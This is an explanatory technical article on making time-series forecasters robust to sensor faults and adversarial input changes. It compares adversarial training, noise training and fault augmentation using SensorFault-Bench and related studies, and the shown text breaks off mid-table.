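# Adversarial training, randomized training and fault augmentation for time-series forecasters: which faults each protects against

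## Forecasters, sensor faults and how their effect is measured

Time-series forecasting predicts a quantity's future values from a record of its past values. In wind farms, road networks, factories and air-quality stations, that record comes from physical sensors. These sensors sometimes lose calibration, freeze at one reading or disconnect from the network, and occasionally someone tampers with them. Any of these problems can make a forecasting model predict poorly even when the process being measured is running normally.

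Three training methods aim to make such models less fragile by changing their training inputs. Adversarial training alters the inputs, within a size limit, in the direction that most increases the current model's error. Randomized training adds random noise to them. Fault augmentation injects simulated sensor failures. The methods protect against different failures, and comparing them requires testing them on the same set of failures and scoring them the same way.

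Researchers rank forecasting models almost entirely by their accuracy on intact data, according to *Latent Channel Completion for Forecasting in Sensor Networks with Failed Detectors* (2026), which cites several recent studies arguing that this ranking does not hold in deployment. The main evidence on how the three training methods compare comes from *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2026). Its test suite, SensorFault-Bench, corrupts the inputs of trained models in eight fixed ways on four real datasets and records how much the error grows. The fault definitions and error measures below come from that paper.

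### What a forecaster receives and returns

A forecaster is a model that predicts future values from a window of past readings. Its input is a table with one row per time step and one column per channel (one measured series). The model predicts one or more target channels over a number of future steps, called the horizon.

One of the four datasets in SensorFault-Bench comes from the Tiantan air-quality station in Beijing. The forecaster receives four days of hourly readings from 12 channels that record pollutants and weather (96 readings per channel, 1,152 in total). It predicts the concentration of fine particles (PM2.5) for each of the next 6 hours. PM2.5 is also one of the input channels, so the forecaster normally has the target's recent history to work from. The other three datasets cover a wind turbine, an electricity transformer and freeway traffic.

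Windmann and colleagues standardize each channel before it enters the model. They subtract the channel's mean and divide by its standard deviation, computing both on the training data only. A value of 0 is then an average reading, and a value of 1 is one standard deviation above average. This puts air pressure and particle counts on one scale, so a single rule such as "add 0.75" can apply to any sensor. The resulting faults are still not physically equal, since an error of 0.75 standard deviations may be trivial for one instrument and implausible for another.

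Forecast errors are also on the standardized scale, so a model that always predicted the training mean would have a mean squared error of about 1 if the test period resembled the training period. A useful model should have an error well below that.

### The five architectures

Windmann and colleagues tested the training methods on five kinds of forecaster, which differ mainly in how they combine readings across time and across channels.

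*Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?* (2022) introduced DLinear, which splits a channel's history into a moving average and a remainder, passes each through one linear layer and adds the results. *An Analysis of Linear Time Series Forecasting Models* (2024) proves that the whole model is still a linear function, so every prediction is a weighted sum of past readings plus a constant.

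The gated recurrent unit (GRU), from *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder-Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation* (2014), reads the window one time step at a time and carries a summary of the earlier steps. At each step, an "update gate" sets how much of the old summary to blend with a new candidate. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) compares this gate to a mixing valve for hot and cold water.

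*ModernTCN* (Luo and Wang, 2024) is a convolutional network that slides a long filter along each channel separately and mixes information between channels in a different layer.

*TSMixer* (2023) uses only multilayer perceptrons, the simplest kind of neural network, with no recurrence, convolution or attention. Its layers alternate between mixing information across time steps and across channels, as *TSKANMixer* (2025) describes.

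PatchTST, from *A Time Series is Worth 64 Words* (2022), processes each channel separately. It cuts the channel's history into short patches and feeds them to a transformer, the architecture behind large language models. It also rescales each input window using that window's mean and spread.

In their original form, DLinear and PatchTST forecast each channel from its own past, so a faulty sensor affects only its own channel's forecast. GRU, ModernTCN and TSMixer combine channels, so a faulty sensor can also disturb the forecasts for other channels, though data from healthy sensors may help compensate for the fault.

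### Eight simulated faults

Each fault in SensorFault-Bench has a severity between 0 and 1. At severity 0 the readings are unchanged, at severity 1 the fault has its strongest setting, and the setting changes linearly in between. For example, drift at half severity adds 0.375 standard deviations.

Severity also controls how many channels a fault affects, except for missing data, which always affects every channel. For the other faults, the number rises with severity from one channel to half of the continuous channels, and the benchmark software picks the channels at random. The Beijing data has 11 continuous channels (the twelfth, wind direction, is a category), so a very mild fault affects one channel, a fault of half severity affects three, and a fault of full severity affects six.

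| Family | Fault | What happens to an affected channel | Strongest setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | Drift | Every reading shifts by the same amount | +0.75 standard deviations |
| Value | Attenuation | Every standardized reading shrinks by the same factor | 25% of its size |
| Value | Noise | Every reading gains its own random Gaussian error | Standard deviation of 1 |
| Value | Spike | One randomly chosen reading jumps upward | +7.5 standard deviations |
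| Timing | Time stretch | Half of the window replays the signal too slowly | 5 times slower |
| Timing | Time compression | Half of the window replays the signal too fast | 10 times faster |
| Availability | Stuck sensor | A run of readings repeats the last valid one | All readings but the first |
| Availability | Missing data | As for a stuck sensor, but in all channels at once | About half of the window |

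**Value faults** change recorded amplitudes. Drift, despite its name, is a constant offset across the window. This reasonably approximates slow miscalibration, because a sensor that drifts over several months barely changes within four days. Attenuation acts on standardized values, so it pulls readings toward the channel's average rather than zero. If air pressure averages 1,010 hectopascals and the true reading is 1,030, full attenuation turns it into 1,015. Noise at full severity is as large as the channel's ordinary variation over the whole training period.

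A spike can arise when a system stores an out-of-range reading as a code and later decodes it as an extreme number. It is by far the largest change to any single reading, but it affects only one of the 96. The sum of squared changes over an affected channel is about 56 for a full spike, 54 for full drift and, on average, 96 for full noise. By this measure, the spike and the drift are about equally large and differ only in how they are spread over time.

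Drift and spikes are always positive in the standard test. Windmann and colleagues reran the untreated models with both faults made negative, and each model's worst fault stayed in the same family.

**Timing faults** stretch or compress the time base of a channel, as a wrong clock rate or poor synchronization would. The procedure interpolates linearly between neighbouring readings, then samples the resulting curve at the wrong speed to get a new value for each hour. Under the strongest stretch, the 48 affected hours contain less than 10 hours of the original signal.

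When time compression steps through the history ten times too fast, it soon runs out of readings and repeats the last one in the window. This repeated value fills an average of 86% of the affected stretch at full severity and 29% across all severities. Severe time compression therefore has much in common with a stuck sensor. This similarity does not distort the headline scores, because Windmann and colleagues found that time compression was not the worst fault for any of the models they checked.

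**Availability faults** remove information. Live systems commonly fill a gap by repeating the last valid reading, and SensorFault-Bench does the same, so stuck sensors and missing data both produce flat segments. Stuck sensors freeze at separate times and can stay frozen for nearly the whole window, whereas missing data interrupts all channels together for a shorter time, as a power cut or maintenance would. In both cases, the forecaster receives no signal that the flat segment is artificial. Some forecasters accept a marker for missing values, but the benchmark does not test them. Such a marker would not help with a stuck sensor, which keeps sending plausible numbers, unless a separate fault detector caught it.

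A short series shows how differently the families act. Take five readings that rise steadily from a channel whose standard deviation is 20.

| | Hour 1 | Hour 2 | Hour 3 | Hour 4 | Hour 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
| Drift, full severity | 25 | 35 | 45 | 55 | 65 |
| Time stretch, 2 times slower | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 |
| Stuck sensor from hour 3 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

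Drift preserves the shape of the series but shifts its level. The stretched series starts at the right level but climbs half as fast, and the stuck sensor shows no climb. A simple forecaster that extends the most recent trend by one hour would predict 60 from the clean series, 75 under drift, 35 under the stretch and 20 with the stuck sensor.

The faults have documented origins, but their strongest settings are partly a matter of convention. Studies of aerospace sensors report constant biases of 1.2% to 60% of the nominal value and gain factors between 0.3 and 0.7. Studies of sensor networks report stuck values and one-step spikes. Timing faults are also documented, but the literature gives no usable scale for them. Windmann and colleagues chose the strongest settings to be severe and comparable across datasets, and did not estimate how often faults of each size occur in the field. They also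 chose to cap the number of faulty channels at half, although in one real episode they cite, a low battery corrupted every temperature sensor on a buoy.

### Why the target stays clean

The faults alter only the input window. The prediction is still scored against the future values the sensors recorded, called the forecast target. In the example above, the target for hour 6 is 60 in all four rows.

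There are two reasons to score forecasts against clean future values even when the input history is corrupted. First, someone who runs a wind turbine wants to know how much power it will produce, not what a broken meter will display. Windmann, Boschmann and colleagues (2025) call predicting faulty sensor values "infeasible or undesirable" in *Quantifying Robustness*, an earlier benchmark from the same group. Second, if the same model forecasts the same future once from a clean history and once from a corrupted one, the fault alone accounts for any change in error.

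The convention also limits which faults the test can cover. If a control system reacts to a faulty thermometer by switching off a heater, the room actually gets colder, and the recorded future no longer shows what would have happened. Scoring a forecaster in that situation would require a simulator of the whole system, so SensorFault-Bench leaves out faults that feed back into the process.

### Faults and attacks

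All eight faults follow rules that do not depend on the forecaster, whereas an attack is a change to the input computed against a particular model. *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) formulates this as finding the change, within a size limit, that drives the model's forecast furthest from a reference, such as its original forecast. The limit caps both the change to any one reading and the share of readings that the attacker may change.

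Attackers also differ in their aims and in what they know. Some want to make the forecast worse, while others want to steer it toward a chosen result, such as a reversed trend. An attacker who has the model's parameters can calculate which input changes will do the most damage, but one who can only submit inputs and observe the forecasts must find them by trial and error. Zhang and colleagues attacked six large pretrained forecasters and found that very small, well-chosen changes could flip a trend or shift a forecast's level.

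Engineers who study industrial control systems distinguish faults from attacks in much the same way. *Cyber Attack and Machine Induced Fault Detection and Isolation Methodologies* (2020) describes faults as obeying the physics of the equipment, whereas an intelligent adversary injects an attack on purpose. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches* (2022) emphasizes that an attacker can study the system beforehand and target its weak points.

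The data alone may not reveal whether a fault or an attack has occurred, since an adversary can design an attack to look like a fault, as *On Distinguishability of Anomalies as Physical Faults or Actuation Cyberattacks* (2023) points out. They differ in how the corruption came about. If a saboteur who knows nothing about the forecaster adds a fixed offset to a sensor, the offset affects the forecast as ordinary drift would. If the saboteur uses the model's parameters to work out the most damaging offset for each hour, the corruption is an attack in the sense used here, even if the offsets are tiny.

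Adversarial tests measure how much adversarial noise a model can absorb, whereas fault tests identify which failure mechanism breaks it. *TS-Fault* (2026), another benchmark that uses named faults, draws this distinction. Windmann and colleagues exclude attacks from their scoring because an attack depends on the model under test and does not represent a fixed sensor failure. SensorFault-Bench therefore scores adversarially trained models without attacking them. Whether training against computed worst cases also protects against drift, noise or a frozen sensor has to be tested empirically.

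### How to score the damage

The basic measure is mean squared error, the average squared difference between predicted and actual values. **Clean error** is the mean squared error on unaltered test inputs.

To measure error under a fault, Windmann and colleagues draw 10,000 test windows per dataset. For each window, they pick a severity uniformly at random between 0 and 1, apply the fault and compute the forecast error. The model's error under that fault is the average over all windows. Unlike testing only at full strength, averaging over severities can distinguish two models that do equally badly under the strongest fault but begin to fail at different severities. Clean and corrupted runs use the same windows, so no fault is tested on an easier sample than another.

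Every model has eight errors, one per fault, and its **fault-time error** is the largest of them. **Degradation** is the error under a fault divided by the clean error, so 1 means no harm and 2 means the error has doubled. The worst-fault degradation is the largest of the eight ratios. It always belongs to the same fault as the fault-time error, because all eight ratios have the same denominator. Both measures take the worst of eight named faults after averaging over severities and random draws. This is much milder than the worst case of an attack, which searches for the most harmful input.

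In their 2025 benchmark, Windmann and colleagues multiplied the scores for all disturbances instead of taking the maximum, so several moderate weaknesses could together produce a poor result. The maximum ignores the other seven faults but identifies the most harmful one.

A forecaster can have lower degradation than another but higher fault-time error. On the freeway data, a naive rule that repeats the previous day's readings has a worst-fault degradation of 1.210, against 1.676 for PatchTST, but its fault-time error is 1.537, against 0.759 for PatchTST. The naive rule degrades less because its forecasts are already poor without faults. For the same reason, a training method can improve every forecast and still raise degradation if it reduces clean error by a larger proportion than fault-time error.

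Windmann and colleagues judge a training method by comparing each treated model with an **untreated baseline**, which has the same architecture and training data but no robustness method. The **paired difference** is the treated model's score minus the baseline's, so a negative number means improvement. One example is DLinear with adversarial training on the Beijing data, using figures from the first of three complete training runs.

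| | Untreated baseline | Adversarially trained | Paired difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean error | 0.329 | 0.328 | −0.001 |
| Fault-time error | 0.536 | 0.425 | −0.111 |
| Worst-fault degradation | 1.628 | 1.293 | −0.335 |

Noise is the worst fault for the untreated model and raises its error by 63%. After adversarial training, the worst fault raises the error by 29%, and accuracy on clean data is almost unchanged. The worst fault may differ between the two models, so a paired difference can compare one model's error under noise with the other's under drift.

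## Adversarial training: learning from worst-case inputs

Windmann and colleagues trained DLinear on generic adversarial attacks, without simulated sensor faults, and it still handled noise on the Beijing data better than its baseline. The most harmful changes to an input window depend on the model's current parameters, so an algorithm has to search for them again before every update.

### The min-max objective

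Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that minimize the average loss L between the forecast f(x; θ) and the actual future y. Adversarial training places a maximization inside that minimization:

> minimize over θ: the average over training windows of [ the maximum over δ, with every |δ| ≤ ε, of L( f(x + δ; θ), y ) ]

Here δ is a table of changes, one per reading, and ε is the size limit. The inner problem finds the change that most harms the current model's forecast, and the outer problem adjusts the parameters to make the forecast accurate despite that change. For a forecaster, L is usually the mean squared error. The target y stays clean, as it does in the fault tests. A common variant, which *ForecastGAN* (2025) describes, trains on clean and altered windows together.

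### The PGD loop

Solving the inner problem exactly is impractical for a large neural network. Projected gradient descent (PGD) approximates the solution in a loop:

1. Take a batch of training windows and give every reading a starting change, either zero or a random value within the limit.
2. Run the forecaster on the altered windows and compute the squared error against the actual future.
3. Compute the gradient of that error with respect to each reading. Its sign shows whether raising or lowering the reading would make the forecast worse.
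4. Move each change by a fixed step α in the harmful direction.
5. Cut any change that now exceeds the limit back to the limit. This is the "projection" in the name.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 a set number of times while holding the model's parameters fixed.
7. Compute the error on the final altered windows and update the parameters to reduce it.

A simple forecasting rule extends the latest trend by one hour, so its forecast is twice the last reading minus the one before. Suppose the last two readings, in standardized units, are 0.4 and 0.6, and the next true value is 0.7. With a limit of 0.1 and a step of 0.04, the search runs as follows.

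| | Change to earlier reading | Change to last reading | Forecast | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.010 |
| Step 1 | −0.04 | +0.04 | 0.92 | 0.048 |
| Step 2 | −0.08 | +0.08 | 1.04 | 0.116 |
| Step 3, after projection | −0.10 | +0.10 | 1.10 | 0.160 |

The attack lowers one reading and raises the next, which makes the trend look steeper. The squared error grows 16-fold, although each reading moves by at most 0.1 standard deviations. A drift of the same size would raise both readings by 0.1, giving a forecast of 0.90 and a squared error of only 0.04.

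The parameter update then changes the rule's weights. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight on the last reading goes from 2 to about 1.94, and the weight on the earlier one goes from −1 to about −1.02. This lowers the forecast for the altered window from 1.10 to 1.05, a little closer to the true value of 0.7.

A random start matters when the original forecast is perfect, because the squared error then has zero gradient and a search starting from the unaltered window would never move.

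Two older attacks are simpler forms of this search. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step of the full size ε. The basic iterative method (BIM) takes several smaller steps from the unaltered window and applies the limit after each one, so it is essentially PGD without the random start. In the example, FGSM would reach the final row in one step, because the gradient signs of a linear rule stay the same as the input moves. In a nonlinear network they can change, so several small steps usually find a more harmful input than one large step.

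Each step of the search needs a forward and a backward pass through the model, about as much computation as an ordinary update. Ten steps therefore raise the computation per update about elevenfold, whereas FGSM roughly doubles it. The increase matters most for datasets with many channels. The freeway data, with 862 channels, took 82% of the 624 GPU-hours that Windmann and colleagues used to train all models and methods in their main run.

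### What the size limit means for sensor data

PGD training usually limits the change to each reading separately, which is called an L∞ limit. Windmann and colleagues use this kind of limit and standardize every channel, so their limit, ε, is measured in standard deviations. If a temperature channel has a standard deviation of 12 degrees, an ε of 0.1 allows an error of up to 1.2 degrees in either direction at every hour. The attack can change all 1,152 readings in a Beijing window at once, each by up to ε.

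The limit ε can be too small or too large. If it is very small, the altered windows hardly differ from the originals and the model learns little from them. If it is as large as the channel's ordinary variation, an attack can make a rising history indistinguishable from a flat one. The safest forecast is then close to the average, which reduces accuracy on clean data. Windmann and colleagues choose among candidate settings by error on clean validation data, not by performance under faults.

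Other studies scale the limit differently. Zhang and colleagues multiply it by the variance of each input window, which allows larger changes in a volatile window than in a calm one. So limits from different papers are not directly comparable, even when the numbers are similar.

### From image classifiers to forecasters

Adversarial training comes from image recognition. Krishan, Mohapatra and colleagues, in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting*, trace FGSM to a 2015 paper by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, and BIM to a 2017 paper by Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio. Zhang and colleagues credit PGD to Aleksander Madry and four co-authors, whose *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2018) made the min-max problem the standard way to describe adversarial training.

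In 2020, Mode and Hoque applied FGSM and BIM to convolutional and recurrent forecasters, according to *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (2026). Later researchers added features such as a penalty on jagged changes, but *Fre-CW* (2025) notes that most design ideas still come from work on images.

*Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* points out that existing attacks compute their changes for each forecasting window independently. This approach, inherited from work on images, suits time series badly because consecutive windows overlap. If a 96-hour window moves forward one hour at a time, the same reading appears in 96 windows, and the attack may give it 96 different false values, although a real sensor records only one. Tests that attack each window separately can therefore overstate what an attacker could do to a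 continuous stream.

### Training against a learned attacker

Liu, Park and colleagues (2022) asked in *Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting* whether an attacker could spoil the forecast of one series without changing that series. For example, an attacker might distort the forecast for one stock by moving the prices of a few others.

The attack used by Liu and colleagues cannot change the target series and can alter only a set number of others. It can change each reading by up to half of the largest past reading, which is a lot for an attack meant to go unnoticed. The attacker tries to push the forecast toward half or double its original value, and Liu and colleagues report the result for whichever target damages the forecast more.

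The attack has two versions. The first runs PGD on all series, then keeps only the changes to the series with the largest total change. The second is a learned attacker that alters each series with some probability and draws the changes from a Gaussian distribution. An optimizer tunes both the probability and the distribution to do the most damage.

The defence alternates between training a learned attacker and training the forecaster, keeping the other fixed each time. It updates the attacker to increase the squared error of the forecasts, and updates the forecaster to make the actual future more probable given the altered history. PGD training runs a new search for each window, but this defence trains one attacker for the whole dataset. Liu and colleagues set the attacker to alter about five series during training, because the defender does not know in advance which series a real attack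 will target or how many it will alter.

They tested the defence on DeepVAR, a recurrent network that forecasts a joint probability distribution for ten series. The data covered road occupancy in San Francisco, household and business electricity use, New York taxi rides and Wikipedia page views. Each cell below gives the weighted quantile loss without the defence, then with it. This loss measures how far the predicted distribution lies from the actual value, so lower is better. The attacks could alter every series except the targets. The clean figures come from the runs with the PGD-based attack.

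| Dataset | No attack | PGD-based attack | Learned attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 0.228 → 0.184 | 0.464 → 0.197 | 0.408 → 0.191 |
| Electricity | 0.285 → 0.215 | 0.828 → 0.750 | 1.032 → 0.647 |
| Taxi | 1.214 → 1.045 | 2.561 → 2.237 | 2.482 → 1.492 |
| Wikipedia | 0.165 → 0.233 | 0.628 → 0.219 | 0.846 → 0.291 |

The attack also works when it alters fewer series. On the electricity data, the PGD-based version raised the loss by 20% when it altered one series and doubled the loss when it altered five.

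With every other series under attack, the defence lowered the loss on all four datasets. Some of this gain reflects better forecasting in general, because the defended model also had a lower clean loss on three of the four. Dividing the attacked loss by the clean loss separates robustness from this general improvement, just as degradation does for sensor faults. Under the learned attack, which resembles the one used in training, this ratio fell on every dataset, including from 2.0 to 1.4 on the taxi data. Under the PGD-based attack, the taxi ratio stayed at 2.1 and the electricity ratio rose from 2.9 to 3.5, while the other two fell. The losses vary widely (for electricity under the PGD-based attack, 0.83 ± 0.40 without the defence and 0.75 ± 0.43 with it), so single differences are weak evidence. Still, the pattern suggests that the defence works best against the kind of attacker it trained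 with.

However, the defence increased the loss from 0.72 to 0.81 when the learned attack altered only three electricity series. Under the full PGD-based attack on electricity, it improved the quantile loss but increased the average percentage error of the central forecast from 101% to 125%.

Liu and colleagues also tested the defence on Informer, a transformer that returns a single prediction, as the forecasters in SensorFault-Bench do. On the traffic data, the full PGD-based attack raised Informer's mean squared error from 0.055 to 1.31. The defence had helped another architecture, but it raised Informer's clean error to 0.064 and its attacked error to 2.18. Training on random noise instead lowered the attacked error to 0.83. When Informer forecast a week ahead instead of a day, the defence made little difference under the full attack (1.18, against 1.21 without it).

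### Training on stored attacks

Krishan and colleagues (2024) used a simpler procedure. Their first forecaster is an LSTM, a recurrent network related to the GRU, which predicts a household's power use for the next day. They attacked the trained model with FGSM or BIM at five sizes, added the altered copies to the original data with the correct targets, and retrained on the combined set, which was six times its original size. They computed the training attacks only once, against the original model, whereas the min-max loop repeats the search during training.

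Their second defence, model hardening, modifies gradients rather than inputs. After each ordinary update, it shifts the gradients of the network's weights by a fixed or random amount and runs a second round of training.

They then repeated the experiment on a second dataset, nine years of hard disk records from the data centres of the storage company Backblaze, using a different LSTM to predict how many days remain before a disk fails. This shows whether the procedure works on new data, but not whether a defended model stays robust when transferred to another task.

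The table gives the root mean squared error under the strongest attack of each type. For hardening, it shows the better of the fixed and random versions.

| Data and attack | Original model, no attack | Original model, attacked | Adversarial training, attacked | Hardening, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household power, FGSM | 0.076 | 0.375 | 0.093 | 0.099 |
| Household power, BIM | 0.076 | 0.458 | 0.107 | 0.122 |
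| Hard disks, FGSM | 0.072 | 0.298 | 0.048 | 0.116 |
| Hard disks, BIM | 0.072 | 0.361 | 0.013 | 0.082 |

Adversarial training gave the lowest error under attack in all four cases. Hardening was nearly as good on the household data but less reliable on the hard-disk data, where both versions had a higher error (0.125 and 0.142) than the undefended model (0.124) under the weakest FGSM attack.

Attack sizes depend on how the data were scaled, so they can't be compared directly with sensor faults. Krishan and colleagues scaled the household readings to run from 0 to 1, so their largest attack, 0.25, could shift a reading by a quarter of its channel's range. If a channel's standard deviation is a tenth of its range, that shift is 2.5 standard deviations, more than three times the strongest drift in SensorFault-Bench. They scaled the hard-disk readings to run from 0 to 255 and used attacks of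 size 3 to 11. An attack of size 0.2 roughly quadrupled the household error under FGSM but raised the hard-disk error by less than 5%, because 0.2 is a tiny fraction of a 255-point range.

The paper's headline result is a 72.41% cut in error on the household data and a 94.81% cut on the hard-disk data. These figures compare the original model's average error under BIM with the retrained model's error on clean data. Comparing both models on attacked data gives a cut of about 67% for the household data and about 95% for the hard-disk data.

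Part of the hard-disk gain comes from better forecasting on clean data, since adversarial training with BIM also reduced the clean error from 0.072 to 0.013. The published algorithm also tests the retrained model on attacks computed against the original model. New attacks computed against the retrained model would be a harder test. The retrained model's error under BIM stays at 0.013 for every attack size from 3 to 11, which would be surprising if the attacks had targeted that model.

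### Pretrained forecasters and live data

Recent work has mostly studied attacks on newer kinds of forecasting systems, such as large pretrained models, which learn from many datasets and then predict unfamiliar series without further training. Zhang and colleagues attacked several of these models with 300 PGD steps, which raised TimesFM's error on solar-power data to about 50 times its clean level.

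Another model, TimeMoE, appeared much safer under PGD, which raised its error by 4% to 81%, depending on the dataset. An attack that only submits inputs and observes the forecasts raised it by 37% to 160%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the model's internal switching between sub-networks disrupts the gradients that PGD relies on. Misleading gradients could also undermine adversarial training, because PGD would then supply inputs far from the worst case. The trained model might resist PGD but remain vulnerable to other attacks.

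One possible defence is adversarial fine-tuning, or continuing to train a pretrained model on attacked windows. Zhang and colleagues set out to diagnose weaknesses and left adversarial training to future work. SensorFault-Bench includes a pretrained forecaster, Chronos-2, but Windmann and colleagues applied the robustness methods only to the five architectures they trained themselves.

Most of these attacks also assume that the attacker can alter any input window without time pressure. In *INTARG*, Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues (2026) consider an attacker who works on a live stream, sees only recent readings and tampers with fewer than 10% of time steps, but still knows the model's parameters. At each step, the system produces a prediction interval, a range that should contain the next value with a chosen probability. When this interval is unusually wide compared with recent ones,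 the attacker alters the input using FGSM, BIM or BIM with momentum.

On data from 25 homes in Austin, Texas, a BIM attack of size 0.05 that used a timing rule to choose when to attack produced a root mean squared error of 0.241 at the attacked steps. The same attack without the rule produced an error of 0.100. Across all settings, the attack with the rule caused up to 2.42 times as much error as the attack without it.

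Better timing may explain only part of that difference. Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues treat a wide interval as a sign of high confidence, but it normally means the model is uncertain. Their attacker therefore tends to attack when forecasts are likely to be poor anyway, and the comparison does not subtract the ordinary error at those times. They also report a 2.17-fold increase on the household power data. Their FGSM and BIM baseline figures for that data match those Krishan and colleagues published for a different model and daily readings, so this comparison is apparently not like for like.

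Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues tested their attack against a detector and did not retrain the forecaster. The detector did worse against the selective attack. For FGSM at size 0.05 on the household data, its F1 score was 0.17 instead of 0.37. F1 accounts for both missed attacks and false alarms, and a perfect detector scores 1. Adversarial training could help here because it does not depend on noticing the attack, but the researchers did not measure its benefit under these live conditions.

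### Resistance to attacks and resistance to faults

The experiments by Liu and colleagues and by Krishan and colleagues show that adversarial training can reduce errors under attacks similar to those used in training. Neither group tested a drifting sensor, a frozen sensor or a faulty clock.

A forecaster that performed well on every input within the size limit would also perform well under any fault that stayed within it. Testing with PGD cannot establish that a forecaster does this, because it finds harmful inputs without ruling out worse ones. Many sensor faults also exceed a small limit. With ε at 0.1, only drifts below a severity of about 0.13 and spikes below about 0.013 stay within it. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 pushes about a third of the affected readings past the limit. The stuck sensor in the earlier five-hour example also exceeds it, ending up 1.5 standard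 deviations below the true reading.

Liu and colleagues' attack looks more like a sensor fault because it makes large changes to a few channels, but unlike a fault, it is aimed at a particular model. They measured the effect of this targeting on one electricity series. An attack computed against a different forecaster raised DeepVAR's loss from 0.288 to 0.322, while one computed against DeepVAR itself raised it to 0.390, about three times the increase. A forecaster can therefore be highly vulnerable to attacks and still tolerate faults of similar size. Any protection against faults that exceed the training limit has to come from a general change in how strongly the forecaster responds to its inputs.

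## Randomized training: learning from noisy inputs

Like adversarial training, randomized training is meant to make a forecaster less sensitive to changes in its inputs. It adds random noise to every training window instead of searching for an attack, and keeps the true future values as the target.

### The procedure

The objective replaces the inner maximization of adversarial training with an average:

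> minimize over θ: the average over training windows and random draws of ζ of L( f(x + ζ; θ), y )

Here ζ is a table of random numbers, one per reading, usually from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Training repeats five steps:

1. Take a batch of training windows.
2. Draw a new random number for every reading.
3. Add these numbers to the readings and leave the target unchanged.
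4. Run the forecaster on the noisy windows and compute the error against the actual future.
5. Update the parameters to reduce that error.

Because the noise is new each time, the forecaster practically never receives the same version of a window twice.

The trend rule from the PGD example forecasts 0.80 from readings of 0.4 and 0.6, when the true next value is 0.7. Suppose σ is 0.1 and one draw raises the earlier reading by 0.03 and lowers the last one by 0.05. The forecast becomes 0.67, which is by chance closer to the true value than the clean forecast. Over many draws the squared error averages 0.060, compared with 0.010 on the clean readings and 0.160 under the PGD attack with a limit of 0.1.

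The gap between the effects of random and worst-case changes grows with the length of the window, because independent random errors partly cancel. If a forecaster averaged 96 readings, an attack that raised each by 0.1 would move the forecast by 0.1, while random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 would typically move it by about 0.01.

Training with random noise also takes much less compute than adversarial training. Each update needs one forward and one backward pass, as in ordinary training, plus the negligible work of drawing random numbers. Ten-step PGD takes about eleven times as much compute because it repeatedly computes gradients for each update.

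### Choosing the noise

The noise can have a fixed standard deviation or one proportional to each reading. Suppose a wind turbine produces 2,000 kW in one hour and 20 kW in another. Fixed noise might have a standard deviation of 50 kW in both hours, whereas noise scaled to 10% of the reading would have a standard deviation of 200 kW in the first and 2 kW in the second. Scaled noise suits instruments whose errors grow with the quantity they measure, but it never alters a reading of zero.

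In standardized data, zero means an average reading, so noise scaled to the size of each reading would leave average readings almost unchanged and disturb unusual ones most. Fixed noise makes more sense for such data. Fixed Gaussian noise also closely resembles the noise fault in SensorFault-Bench, which adds the same kind of error to some channels, so training with it comes close to training on one of the eight test faults.

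The noise level involves the same trade-off as the size limit in adversarial training. Liu and colleagues compared three levels of scaled noise on their electricity data. The table gives the weighted quantile loss when the PGD-based attack could alter all nine series other than the target.

| Training noise | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.285 | 0.828 |
| 10% | 0.229 | 0.841 |
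| 20% | 0.232 | 0.824 |
| 30% | 0.300 | 0.795 |

The highest level gave the lowest loss under attack and the highest loss on clean data, but the differences under attack were small compared with the spread of the results. No level was best for every number of attacked series. Liu and colleagues used 10% in their main experiments.

### A definition of robustness for probabilistic forecasts

*Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* (Yoon, Park and colleagues, 2022) studies noise training in forecasters that return a probability distribution for each future step. It first defines what it means for such a forecast to be stable.

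Under their definition, a forecaster is ε–η robust at a given history if changing that history by less than η always moves the forecast distribution at every future step by less than ε. They measure this movement by the 1-Wasserstein distance, which here equals the average gap between matching quantiles of the two distributions. If a corrupted reading raises every quantile of a power forecast by 3 kW, the distance is 3 kW.

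The definition also covers changes that should alter the forecast in a known way. For example, when a new reading arrives and the window moves forward by an hour, the forecasts for the remaining hours should stay roughly the same.

This definition of stability does not require accuracy. A forecaster that returned the same distribution for every history would satisfy it perfectly, so the experiments also have to measure error against actual future values.

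### The attack and the test

Yoon and colleagues defended against an attack that Dang-Nhu and colleagues introduced in 2020. The attack searches for a small change to the history that pushes the average forecast for chosen future steps toward a false target. Yoon and colleagues tried several targets and search settings and recorded the largest resulting error. They computed the attacks against each model separately, so no defended model could look robust just because the attacks were designed for another model.

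To measure the size of an attack, the procedure divides each change by the reading it alters, squares the results, adds them up and takes the square root. In a window of 96 readings, an attack of size 0.2 could change every reading by about 2% or a single reading by 20%. An attack of size 1.4 could change every reading by about 14%.

Yoon and colleagues used DeepAR, a recurrent network that predicts one series step by step and feeds each prediction back in as input for the next. They used four datasets: exchange rates, the daily series of the M4 forecasting competition, road traffic and electricity use. They trained with noise scaled to 10% of each reading and repeated every experiment ten times.

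Yoon and colleagues used the same procedure as the one above, except that their training targets were also noisy. This is because DeepAR trains on windows cut from a longer series, and they added noise to the whole series.

### Results at small and large attack sizes

The table shows the error at the last forecast step when the attack targeted that step, first for ordinary training and then for training with noise. The measure is normalized deviation, the total absolute error divided by the total of the actual values, so 0.05 means the errors add up to 5% of that total.

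| Dataset | No attack | Size 0.2 | Size 0.8 | Size 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange rates | 0.036 → 0.022 | 0.065 → 0.023 | 0.194 → 0.054 | 0.243 → 0.215 |
| M4 daily | 0.062 → 0.056 | 0.114 → 0.062 | 0.321 → 0.135 | 0.442 → 0.493 |
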